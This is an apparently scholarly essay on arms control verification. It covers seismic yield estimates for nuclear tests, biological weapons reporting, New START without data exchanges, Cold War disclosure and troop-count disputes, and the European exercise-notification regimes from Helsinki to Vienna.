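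Seismologists estimate yield from the *body-wave magnitude*, written m_b, which measures the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The relation is roughly:

**m_b = a + b × log₁₀(Y)**

Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the test site. For hard rock at the American site in Nevada, a widely used fit gives a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the values are about 4.45 and 0.75.

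The difference comes largely from the rock deep below each site. The upper mantle under Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. Under Kazakhstan it is older and colder, so more of the energy reaches distant stations. With the values above, a 150-kiloton explosion would register at about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would estimate the yield of a legal test at about 460 kilotons.

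American analysts knew about this bias and corrected for it, but they disagreed about by how much. The best way to settle the question was to get the true yields of some past Soviet tests and compare them with the recorded magnitudes. Under the treaty's protocol, each side would give the other the yields, times and locations of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, along with information about the rock. But the exchange would happen only when the two sides ratified the treaty.

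The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 but didn't ratify it until 1990. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime. The Reagan administration declined to seek ratification until it had better means of verification. This delayed the exchange of data that would have improved verification, because the two sides were to exchange it only when they ratified the treaty.

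In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit, though the evidence was ambiguous. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. The accusation seems to have arisen at least partly from an uncertain conversion factor.

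Seismic estimates were also subject to random error. American officials put the uncertainty of a single estimate at about a factor of two, so a test that appeared to have a yield of 150 kilotons might have been anything from 75 to 300. Both countries had military reasons to test close to the limit, where this error made it hardest to tell compliant tests from violations.

In 1988 the two sides agreed to measure each other's explosions at close range in the Joint Verification Experiment. They carried out one test in Nevada in August and another in Kazakhstan in September, and each country brought its own equipment to the other's site. The Americans preferred a method that used a cable in a hole near the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, so scientists could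 also check the seismic method against the close-range result.

A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site for a planned test above 35. The treaty finally entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, too late for the new verification measures to be used on any Soviet explosion under the treaty.

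### A ban on weapons that nobody could see

The Biological Weapons Convention was far harder to verify than either of the nuclear limits. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It required no declarations and created no inspectorate. A state that suspected a violation could consult the accused state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

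Governments accepted this partly because they seemed to lose little from the ban. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when its officials judged them of limited military use. The ceiling was zero and no state declared a stock, so each had to rely on its own intelligence services to look for anything the others had hidden.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. It used a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. A factory that grows anthrax looks much like a vaccine factory from above, and both can use the same fermentation tanks.

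The clearest outside sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. They learned the real scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on the future of arms control, lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that Russia did not fully comply with.

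Members of the convention first agreed to exchange data in 1986, through annual reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the reports to cover vaccine plants, defence research and past weapons programmes. The reports are a political commitment that the treaty does not require, and no international body checks them. Until the early 2020s, fewer than half of the members submitted a report in any given year.

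The Soviet Union did submit reports, starting in 1987, while it continued the secret programme, so states' failure to take part was only some of the problem. A cheating state can easily provide a declaration that inspectors cannot test for completeness, and doing so may even help it look honest.

Negotiators then spent six years on a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits to declared sites. The United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secrets held by drug companies and defence laboratories. In this case, the minimum transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe was probably more than governments would tolerate.

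### New START without reports

New START differs from the other cases because its parties had exchanged data for over a decade. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and, as PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* notes, never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

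Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States did the same in response. But Russia promised to observe the numerical limits voluntarily until the treaty expired. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, the United States announced that it was ready to observe them too.

The two sides had last exchanged totals in September 2022. Albertson and Sokov (2023), in *Beyond New START*, reproduce them:

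| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was 160 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers but only one below the limit on warheads. Satellites can count missiles and bombers well but warheads poorly. Without Russian data and inspections, American analysts could be confident that Russia was within the missile and bomber limit even if their count was off by more than a quarter, but almost any error in their warhead count would leave them unsure whether Russia was within the warhead limit.

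In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It also assessed with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that the department could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit in three successive reports.

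FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that the United States relied on national technical means for its suspicion that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit. A few extra warheads would break the treaty but barely affect the military balance, so by the standard that Miller describes, verification had not failed. The greater danger was that Russia might quickly load many more warheads onto missiles it already had. FAS estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. American submarines could carry perhaps 400 to 500 more. Submarines would have to take turns returning to port for reloading, and the American fleet would need many months to finish. The United States could load hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers within days or weeks.

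These three years offer modest evidence that limits can hold without an exchange of data. American analysts were updating a baseline that inspectors had checked for years, and it became less reliable with each year that passed without new data. The arrangement ended before anyone learned how long it could have lasted. Both countries had also planned their modernisation programmes around the treaty's ceilings, so budgets and production plans may have kept them near those ceilings as much as the law did.

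### Expiry, and the months since

On 22 September 2025, Russia proposed that it and the United States keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never replied formally, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty capped the two countries' strategic weapons.

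Accounts of what replaced New START conflicted. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026) reports that later that month Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, denied knowing of any such agreement. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither country was obliged to show the other that it was doing so.

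The six months passed without a successor. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject. Washington wanted a better treaty that included China, and a source told the paper that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, had warned in testimony to Congress that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored the Russian offer and began to add warheads.

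Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. China still wants both countries to make substantial cuts before it accepts any ceiling.

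### When can a limit do without data?

A state that receives no data must estimate what the other side has. It can confirm compliance only if the highest figure consistent with the evidence does not exceed the ceiling. Whether it can do so depends on the size of the possible error and how far the estimate is below the ceiling. In 2022, the estimate for Russian launchers was 160 below the ceiling and the error was small. Estimates of Soviet nuclear tests could be wrong by a factor of two, so an American analyst could rule out a violation of the 150-kiloton limit only if the estimate was 75 kilotons or less. For biological weapons, the limit was zero and the possible error had no obvious upper bound.

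Monitors make smaller errors when the limited objects are large and fixed, and they get more warning when the objects are slow to build. In 1983, American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade it, and the Soviet Union eventually took it down. States can also design limits around what their satellites can see. The SALT negotiators did this when they froze construction and counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. Such rules work only if the visible object is a good enough stand-in for what the parties care about. Launchers became a poor stand-in for warheads after the introduction of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

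Some analysts of New START's end would drop tight ceilings. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, says the treaty was a "hollow shell" after 2023 and proposes a successor built on inspections and data. The successor would have either no central limits or limits safely above New START's, which would also remove the problem of thin margins.

A wide margin is hard to preserve, however, because each side is allowed to build up to the ceiling. The Soviet Union had filled its allowance of 950 submarine launchers by 1978, and in 2022 Russia was one warhead short of its maximum. A limit that looks loose enough to check from outside when it is signed may become tight within a few years, and then any error in the other side's estimate can lead to an accusation.

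## What happened when data had to be agreed before limits?

During the Cold War, Western governments repeatedly refused to cut their forces until they had Soviet figures they could trust. They took this position on a United Nations census of armed forces in 1949, on a plan for staged disclosure in 1952, and in talks on troops in Central Europe that began in 1973. None of these produced an agreement. The Soviet Union wanted the cuts first, and American documents from the time show that its objection had some substance.

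### The census plan of 1949

In November 1948 the UN General Assembly asked its Commission for Conventional Armaments to start with a census, in which an international body would collect, check and publish full information on every member's troops and non-nuclear weapons. The idea came from France and Belgium, but the United States did much of the preparation. Nash (1949), in *Implementation by the Commission for Conventional Armaments of the General Assembly Resolution*, records that American diplomats gave their allies a detailed paper in April 1949 and that the British suggested France introduce a proposal. France did so in May. Its plan called for a control body that could investigate on site, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Arms Reduction* (1949).

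The Soviet Union wanted limits first. The Press' *Inventory of Armaments* (1949) reports that Jacob Malik, the Soviet delegate, would accept an inventory only after the Security Council's five permanent members had agreed to cut their forces by a third within a year and destroy their atomic bombs. In October he called the French plan an attempt to ferret out information about Soviet forces without revealing anything about atomic weapons. The New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Disarmament Proposal* reports that he proposed a census covering both. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb six weeks earlier, so the French census would have covered most of its military strength while leaving out the main American advantage.

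Jean Chauvel, the French delegate, replied that the General Assembly had given atomic weapons to a separate commission. He mainly argued that the Soviet proposals did not require anyone to verify the figures before the cuts began, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *451st Meeting* (1949). If some figures were false or incomplete, disarmament would favour the dishonest, who could make their cuts in full and still keep their uncounted soldiers.

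The Soviet Union vetoed the census plan in the Security Council on 18 October. The General Assembly approved it by 44 votes to 5 but could not make the Soviet Union take part. American diplomats didn't intend to go much beyond the census plan. The State Department's *Regulation of Conventional Armaments* (1949) advised the delegation to support the plan but to oppose drafting an agreement unless the Soviet attitude changed. It considered a census without verification futile and advised the delegation to resist one.

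### Disclosure in five stages

The Western governments later accepted that a census should include atomic weapons. In a November 1951 speech, President Harry Truman proposed a continuing, checked inventory of all armed forces and armaments (Truman Library, 1951). In *Regulation of Armed Forces and Armaments*, Hickerson sent the Secretary of State an American–British outline from that autumn, which called disclosure "a first and indispensable step". The outline also suggested limits that might follow. Each country could keep forces equal to 1 per cent of its population, up to one million, and spend perhaps 5 per cent of its national product on its military.

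On 5 April 1952 the United States gave the UN's new Disarmament Commission a detailed five-stage plan for "progressive and continuing disclosure and verification".

| Stage | What each state would disclose |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overall strength and general outline of its armed forces |
| 2 | The detailed organisation of those forces, and the plants that supplied basic materials for weapons |
| 3 | Its conventional weapons and its nuclear material, and the plants that made them |
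| 4 | The plants that made atomic and other new weapons |
| 5 | The atomic and other new weapons themselves |

Under the principles in Hickerson's outline, inspectors would verify each stage, and the parties would start the next only after completing it satisfactorily. If a state lied about its troop numbers, the others could find out before revealing anything more sensitive. Disclosure would also continue indefinitely, because a single report would soon be out of date.

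But the order of the stages affected the two sides unequally. The Soviet Union's large army and closed territory were among its most valuable secrets, and it would have had to reveal much about them in the first three stages. The United States would not have had to reveal its atomic weapons until the fifth stage, or at all if the process broke down before then.

American intelligence officials saw this possibility. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* noted that the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so the early phases of a census could give Washington the more valuable information. The CIA recommended releasing the least sensitive facts first and leaving out weapons research altogether. It also expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and doubted that the United States could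 keep its advantage in practice, because inspectors might see things that the plan reserved for later stages.

This supports the Soviet complaint about intelligence, though it doesn't prove that gathering intelligence was the plan's purpose. Soviet leaders also had to consider what would happen if the disclosures didn't lead to disarmament. The United States had a much larger fleet of long-range bombers, and a verified list of bases and factories would have helped it choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

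The United States was also cautious about its secrets. In March 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission (1952), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, commented on a draft of the stages for atomic weapons. It said the government should consider the need for complete agreement on international control of atomic energy before entering the third stage. In other words, the Commission wanted the parties to agree on controls before the United States disclosed its most sensitive information, much as the Soviet Union did.

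The commission also pointed out that delay would make verification harder. Both countries had been accumulating nuclear material for years, and technical checks were becoming less able to show whether a state had declared all of it.

### Would a different order have helped?

According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), France wanted the American plan to have three stages instead of five, while Britain suggested eight and wanted a closer connection to numerical limits. American officials said at the same meeting that they gave priority to discussing disclosure but did not need other governments to approve it before work began on the rest of a disarmament programme. Later that month the United States, Britain and France proposed ceilings on the armed forces of the five great powers.

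The Soviet Union still refused. In November 1952, according to Meyers's *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission*, it wanted a one-third cut, an immediate declaration banning atomic weapons and the disclosure of official figures only. It would accept continuing inspection, but inspectors would have no right to interfere in a state's domestic affairs. Changing the order of the steps would not have been enough to produce an agreement, because the two sides also disagreed about how much inspectors could do.

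The Western reply was strongest on the proposed one-third cut, because nobody could verify it without knowing the original total. An honest cut by both sides would also have preserved the proportional lead of the side with more troops.

Neither side seems to have expected an agreement soon. Meyers wrote that disarmament work brought "little but propaganda benefits", though he thought these large enough to justify continuing. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, had insisted in May that the American proposal was serious, because the government would have to live with it for a long time.

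At the May meeting, Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the panel of consultants, suggested instead that the United States agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union made the same promise. This would show, without inspections, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. The United States did not make the offer, and it exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November.

### Open Skies

President Dwight Eisenhower separated disclosure from disarmament more completely. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, did not require either side to give up weapons. A later study, *Open Skies*, says Eisenhower intended the proposal to test how serious the Soviet Union was about disarmament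 and to reduce the secrecy around its military.

That evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". He said the exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had. Eisenhower denied that he was looking for a propaganda victory. A week later, he told the National Security Council (1955) that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and urged him to take up the proposal.

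Eisenhower may have been sincere, but the exchange would still have been unequal. Soviet officials could learn much about American bases and industry from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings. The United States had no comparable sources in the Soviet Union, so it would have gained more from the flights.

Soviet secrecy also concealed weakness. The State Department's historians note that Khrushchev claimed to have developed many intercontinental missiles. The real number was small for several years, and aerial photographs would have helped expose the bluff.

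In 1956 the United States began to photograph Soviet territory from U-2 aircraft, and satellites followed in 1960. The photographs provided much of the information that Open Skies would have provided, but without Soviet consent. These methods later made it possible to freeze the number of missile launchers under SALT I without an exchange of data, though they were less useful for counting soldiers.

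### Troop cuts in Central Europe

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. Twelve members of NATO met all seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and they were still meeting weekly seven years later, according to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981). They discussed forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on the Western side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Eastern side.

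The two alliances had already argued about what to count. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* reports that the Soviet Union kept Hungary out of the reduction area, which excluded about 40,000 Soviet troops. The two sides left Hungary's status open so the talks could begin. The Soviet Union also objected to the word "balanced" because NATO used it to mean that the Warsaw Pact should make larger cuts.

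NATO proposed that both alliances reduce to the same ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops, so the size of each side's cut depended on how many troops it had at the start. In November 1973 NATO put the figures at about 925,000 for the Warsaw Pact and 777,000 for itself. The Warsaw Pact did not release its own total, 805,000, until the summer of 1976. In a briefing that August, the CIA (1976) estimated that the Pact had 950,000 troops and NATO had 790,000.

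| | Warsaw Pact, by the CIA's count | Warsaw Pact, by its own count | NATO, by the CIA's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops, 1976 | 950,000 | 805,000 | 790,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 250,000 | 105,000 | 90,000 |

By the CIA's count, the Warsaw Pact had 160,000 more troops than NATO. The Eastern count of the Pact's forces was 145,000 lower than the Western one, so almost the whole difference between the alliances was in dispute. If the Western count was right, the Pact had to remove 160,000 more troops than NATO to reach equal levels, whereas the Eastern count made the alliances nearly equal already, so they could make similar cuts.

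In 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted the common ceiling in principle, but the two sides still disagreed about how many troops it had. If it removed 105,000 troops, it would reach the ceiling of 700,000 by its own count but still have 845,000 by the CIA's, and NATO would accuse it of breaking the treaty on the first day.

### Why the counts differed

NATO could ask its own members how many troops they had, but it relied on intelligence estimates for the Warsaw Pact, as the list of sources in a data paper by NATO (1975) suggests. Analysts could identify a division from its barracks and vehicles, but they had to estimate how many soldiers were in it. The CIA counted 58 Warsaw Pact divisions in the area, so an average error of 2,500 soldiers for each division and its supporting units would account for the whole dispute.

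Errors of that size were plausible. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, two of Henry Kissinger's staff told him that the American data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area than it had estimated, and possibly 120,000 more, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. Its previous estimate had been 390,000. The following May, the CIA (1974) and the Pentagon's intelligence agency raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500, because they had underestimated how many divisions had received extra tanks.

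Some of the difference could also have come from definitions. The parties had to decide whether to count border guards, conscripts on construction work and soldiers in jobs that civilians did in other countries. They also had to separate ground troops from air forces, which was difficult even within NATO. American crews of the Hawk air-defence missile belonged to the army, while West German crews belonged to the air force.

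The two sides would have had to compare their figures unit by unit to find where the counts differed. But a list of troop numbers by unit would also have shown which divisions were at full strength and which had few soldiers, so it was much more sensitive than a total for the whole alliance.

### The West drops its condition

On 5 December 1985, after nearly a decade of argument about the figures, NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on data before a treaty. It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500 within a year. Neither alliance would then increase its forces in the area for three years.

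In return NATO wanted stronger verification, including detailed exchanges of information about the parties' units, up to 30 inspections a year by each side, and permanent checkpoints to monitor troops entering and leaving the area. Inspectors would test the figures after the treaty took effect, so the parties did not have to agree on them in advance.

The first cut of 11,500 troops was less than a tenth of the disputed number, too small to show which side was right about the totals. Inspectors would have had to settle that through their visits. In February 1986 the Warsaw Pact offered a similar first cut but rejected the inspection scheme as excessive. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

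### Was the data dispute a pretext?

NATO's concession did not lead to an agreement, which suggests that the argument over figures was not the only obstacle. But this is imperfect evidence, because NATO replaced one demand the Warsaw Pact disliked with another, intrusive inspections. Under either proposal, the Pact would have had to let outsiders check how many soldiers it had.

Soviet aims also made a treaty unlikely. Christoph Bluth, who has studied Warsaw Pact archives, finds that the Eastern side wanted to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's military power. Equal ceilings would have removed its advantage in troops, so a dispute that prevented them suited the East, whether or not it reported its figures honestly.

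Western governments also found the talks useful even without an agreement. In the early 1970s Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to halve the number of American troops in Europe, and the Nixon administration argued that Congress should not make cuts that could be traded for Soviet withdrawals. The administration could use that argument as long as the negotiations continued. NATO also had military reasons for wanting a treaty. According to the foreword to a monograph by Bowman, an American air force officer, NATO entered the talks to counter the Warsaw Pact's strength and avoid an arms race.

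Nobody has shown conclusively whether the Eastern figures of 1976 were false. In a Warsaw Pact record reproduced by Mastny and Byrne (2005), apparently from shortly before the alliance published new figures in 1989, a speaker warned that the data must be objective. He or she said the West already knew the true numbers to within about 10,000 men and would accuse the East of lying if it published lower ones. If Western intelligence was already that accurate in 1976, the Eastern total was far too low, but the American revisions of 1973 make that accuracy doubtful.

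The new figures appeared on 30 January 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that it was the first time the Warsaw Pact had published detailed data on its forces in Europe. But the Warsaw Pact claimed "rough parity", while NATO's report, published two months earlier, showed a large Eastern advantage. Western estimates also conflicted. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* notes that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London gave NATO slightly more troops than the Warsaw Pact.

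This time the disagreement did not block negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, American officials found significant differences between the two sides' figures but thought the Eastern figures were "in the right ballpark" and could help the parties reach an early agreement. The main change was in Soviet policy. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev had promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 without waiting for a treaty, so Moscow had less reason to defend a low count. New talks on conventional forces opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty the following year.

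## What happened when notification came first or stood alone?

While the Vienna troop talks stalled over Soviet figures, the same governments began notifying each other of their military exercises under a separate agreement. It set no limits and did not require them to disclose how many soldiers they had. By 1990 they had turned it into a system of compulsory notice, inspections and yearly data on forces, and in 1992 they agreed to limit the exercises. Other notification schemes, for missile launches and arms sales, never led to ceilings. The naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s went the other way, from ceilings on tonnage to advance notice of warship construction.

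### Helsinki: a voluntary promise

Troops gathering for an exercise look much like troops gathering for an attack. In 1968 the Warsaw Pact held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the months before it invaded. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, was meant to make such gatherings less alarming. Each state agreed to announce any exercise of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and to give its purpose, area, dates and size. This commitment was political and had no legal force. States could choose whether to invite observers, and nobody had a right to inspect. The Soviet Union's commitment covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

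Neither superpower was enthusiastic. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, credits the measures to neutral and non-aligned states, which resented their exclusion from the Vienna talks. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002), in *Success or Failure?*, the Soviet Union would have preferred such measures to follow cuts in forces. It had demanded the same order in the census debates of 1949. Western governments also had reservations. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) records that the allies deliberately left out anything that would restrict military activity and made sure their proposals would not hinder plans to reinforce Europe. The allies did not design the scheme as a first step towards limits on exercises.

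The Warsaw Pact was slow to start giving notice. A NATO report (1975) noted that the Eastern countries had not yet announced any major exercise. A U.S. State Department cable, written about a year and a half after the signing and published in 2014, suggested that the Soviet military, which seemed to have been cut out of the final negotiations, stalled for six months until it reached a compromise with the Foreign Ministry. The cable added that the two exercises the Soviet Union announced might have involved well under 25,000 troops. Moscow may have reported them to improve its record.

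By March 1978 NATO had announced seven exercises above the threshold and the Warsaw Pact six, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of the British Parliament. NATO's study gives the totals about a year later:

| Since August 1975 | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises above 25,000 troops announced | 13 | 9 |
| Of these, exercises with foreign observers invited | 9 | 5 |
| Smaller exercises announced voluntarily | 15 | 2 |

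The study concluded that both alliances had announced every exercise above the threshold. The finding is more credible because the study was a confidential paper by one side's officials, who had little reason to flatter the other. The officials were much less impressed by the quality of the East's notices and observer visits. Hungary announced one of its two smaller exercises a day in advance and the other on the day it began. Observers in the East often got only a few hours, and saw staged demonstrations instead of the real exercise.

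American officials were not entirely happy with NATO either. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, describes a State Department paper that came close to complaining about the Soviet Union's "vigorous approach" to notification, which NATO was not matching. The paper suggested that Moscow wanted a bargaining chip for a review conference in Belgrade, where it expected criticism on other subjects. Notification took little effort, and a government could use a good record on exercises to offset a bad one on human rights.

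The scheme's weakness became obvious in 1981. As the Solidarity movement challenged Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union held a very large exercise, Zapad-81, near the Polish border. Its notice left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, which Western analysts put at about 100,000. The American government later called the omissions a violation. Darilek writes that the exercises were an obvious attempt to intimidate the Poles. A complete notice would have made little difference to them, because a state that wants to intimidate its neighbour is willing to announce its manoeuvres.

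### Stockholm: compulsory notice and inspectors

The next round began before Soviet policy changed. In 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed a disarmament conference whose first phase would cover stronger confidence-building measures. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed in February 1981 that these measures could apply as far east as the Ural Mountains. In September 1983 the 35 states gave the conference a mandate that required the measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable.

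The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed a package of notices, yearly forecasts, observers and inspections. According to the account accompanying the text in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the two sides then spent eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the conference, because the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. Agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept on-site inspection.

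The last dispute was over thresholds. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reports that NATO accepted higher figures than it had wanted, after its military advisers judged that the difference would not matter much. The new rules took effect on 1 January 1987. The table compares them with the earlier and later rules.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 | Vienna, 1992 |
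|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required above | 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As in 1986 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | As in 1986 | Compulsory from 13,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country | Also visits to check data | As in 1990 |
| Yearly data on forces | None | None | Yes | Yes |
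| Limits on exercises | None | Large ones banned unless announced a year or more ahead | As in 1986 | Limits on number and size |

A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. Up to four inspectors could then survey the area for 48 hours, from the ground or the air. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites such as defence installations, but it couldn't refuse the inspection or delay it by disputing the reasons. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

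The agreement also contained a rule that fell between a notification duty and a hard limit. States could hold an exercise of any size, but they could hold one of more than 40,000 troops only if they had listed it in a calendar by 15 November of the previous year. They had to announce exercises of more than 75,000 troops a year before that. A state planning an exercise with 80,000 troops for September 1989 therefore had to announce it by November 1987, confirm it by November 1988 and send the detailed notice in July 1989. A government could no longer respond to a sudden crisis with a huge exercise, as the Soviet Union had done over Poland, and claim to be complying.

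The Stockholm rules had one large gap, which covered alerts, or exercises called without warning the troops involved. A state had to notify others of an alert only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek considered this the main defect of the rules, because a state could still use an alert to frighten a neighbour.

The early record was good. In Hansard (1988), a British minister said that observers could attend eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO exercises in 1987. By April 1988 the two alliances had carried out nine inspections, five in the East and four in the West, and the minister reported no evidence of violations. In Hansard (1989) the government found Warsaw Pact exercises in compliance, and in Hansard (1990) it described challenge inspections as routine. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, found that the reports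 on the first 18 inspections suggested a general will to follow the rules, though he had heard rumours that hosts or inspectors sometimes ignored the spirit of the rules.

These figures show that states announced exercises and admitted inspectors. They don't count unannounced exercises, although 13,000 troops gathered with their vehicles are hard to hide from satellites for long. Exercises were visible and temporary, so notifications were much easier to check than the size of an army.

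### Vienna: data, and finally limits

The Vienna Document of November 1990 added a yearly exchange of information on each state's units, manpower, major weapons and military budgets. Inspectors could visit a unit to check the data. The document also gave states a procedure for questioning each other about unusual military activity and a communications network for sending notices. Fifteen years after Helsinki, states were routinely exchanging much of the information that the troop talks had failed to obtain.

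Limits on exercises took longer. NATO proposed some in 1989 as part of the negotiations on conventional forces, including a rule that would have allowed each state only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every two years. The negotiators dropped these limits to meet their deadline for a treaty in November 1990. Darilek concludes that governments found it easier to give up weapons than to accept restrictions on how they used the ones they kept.

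The states did adopt such limits in the 1992 version of the Vienna Document. Each state could hold only one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks every two years. It could hold six a year above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, with no more than three at once. Only three of the six could exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks. By then the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both ceased to exist, and the governments accepted the limits mostly because few armies still wanted to hold exercises that large.

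Some states have since learned to stay just outside the rules. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, 300 below the threshold at which the Vienna rules required them to invite observers. Western governments estimated that the real total, counting linked exercises elsewhere, was several times higher. Russia also held many surprise exercises, which the exemption for alerts still covered. In early 2023 it refused to join the yearly data exchange.

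Lachowski and Rotfeld had already found many lapses in the 1990s. Most came from a lack of money or experience, and other governments overlooked them. The system could work despite missing paperwork when states were not afraid of each other. It offered little protection in 2021 and 2022, when Russia massed troops around Ukraine. Other governments asked for an explanation under the procedure for unusual military activity and got no satisfactory answer.

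### How much was Gorbachev's doing?

In Europe, voluntary notices were followed by inspections, then data exchanges, then limits, but the steps were unevenly spaced. The obligations on exercises did not change from 1975 to 1985. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and within eighteen months the Soviet Union had accepted inspections that it had resisted since the 1940s. If notices had gradually built trust, the early 1980s should have brought some progress, but relations got worse.

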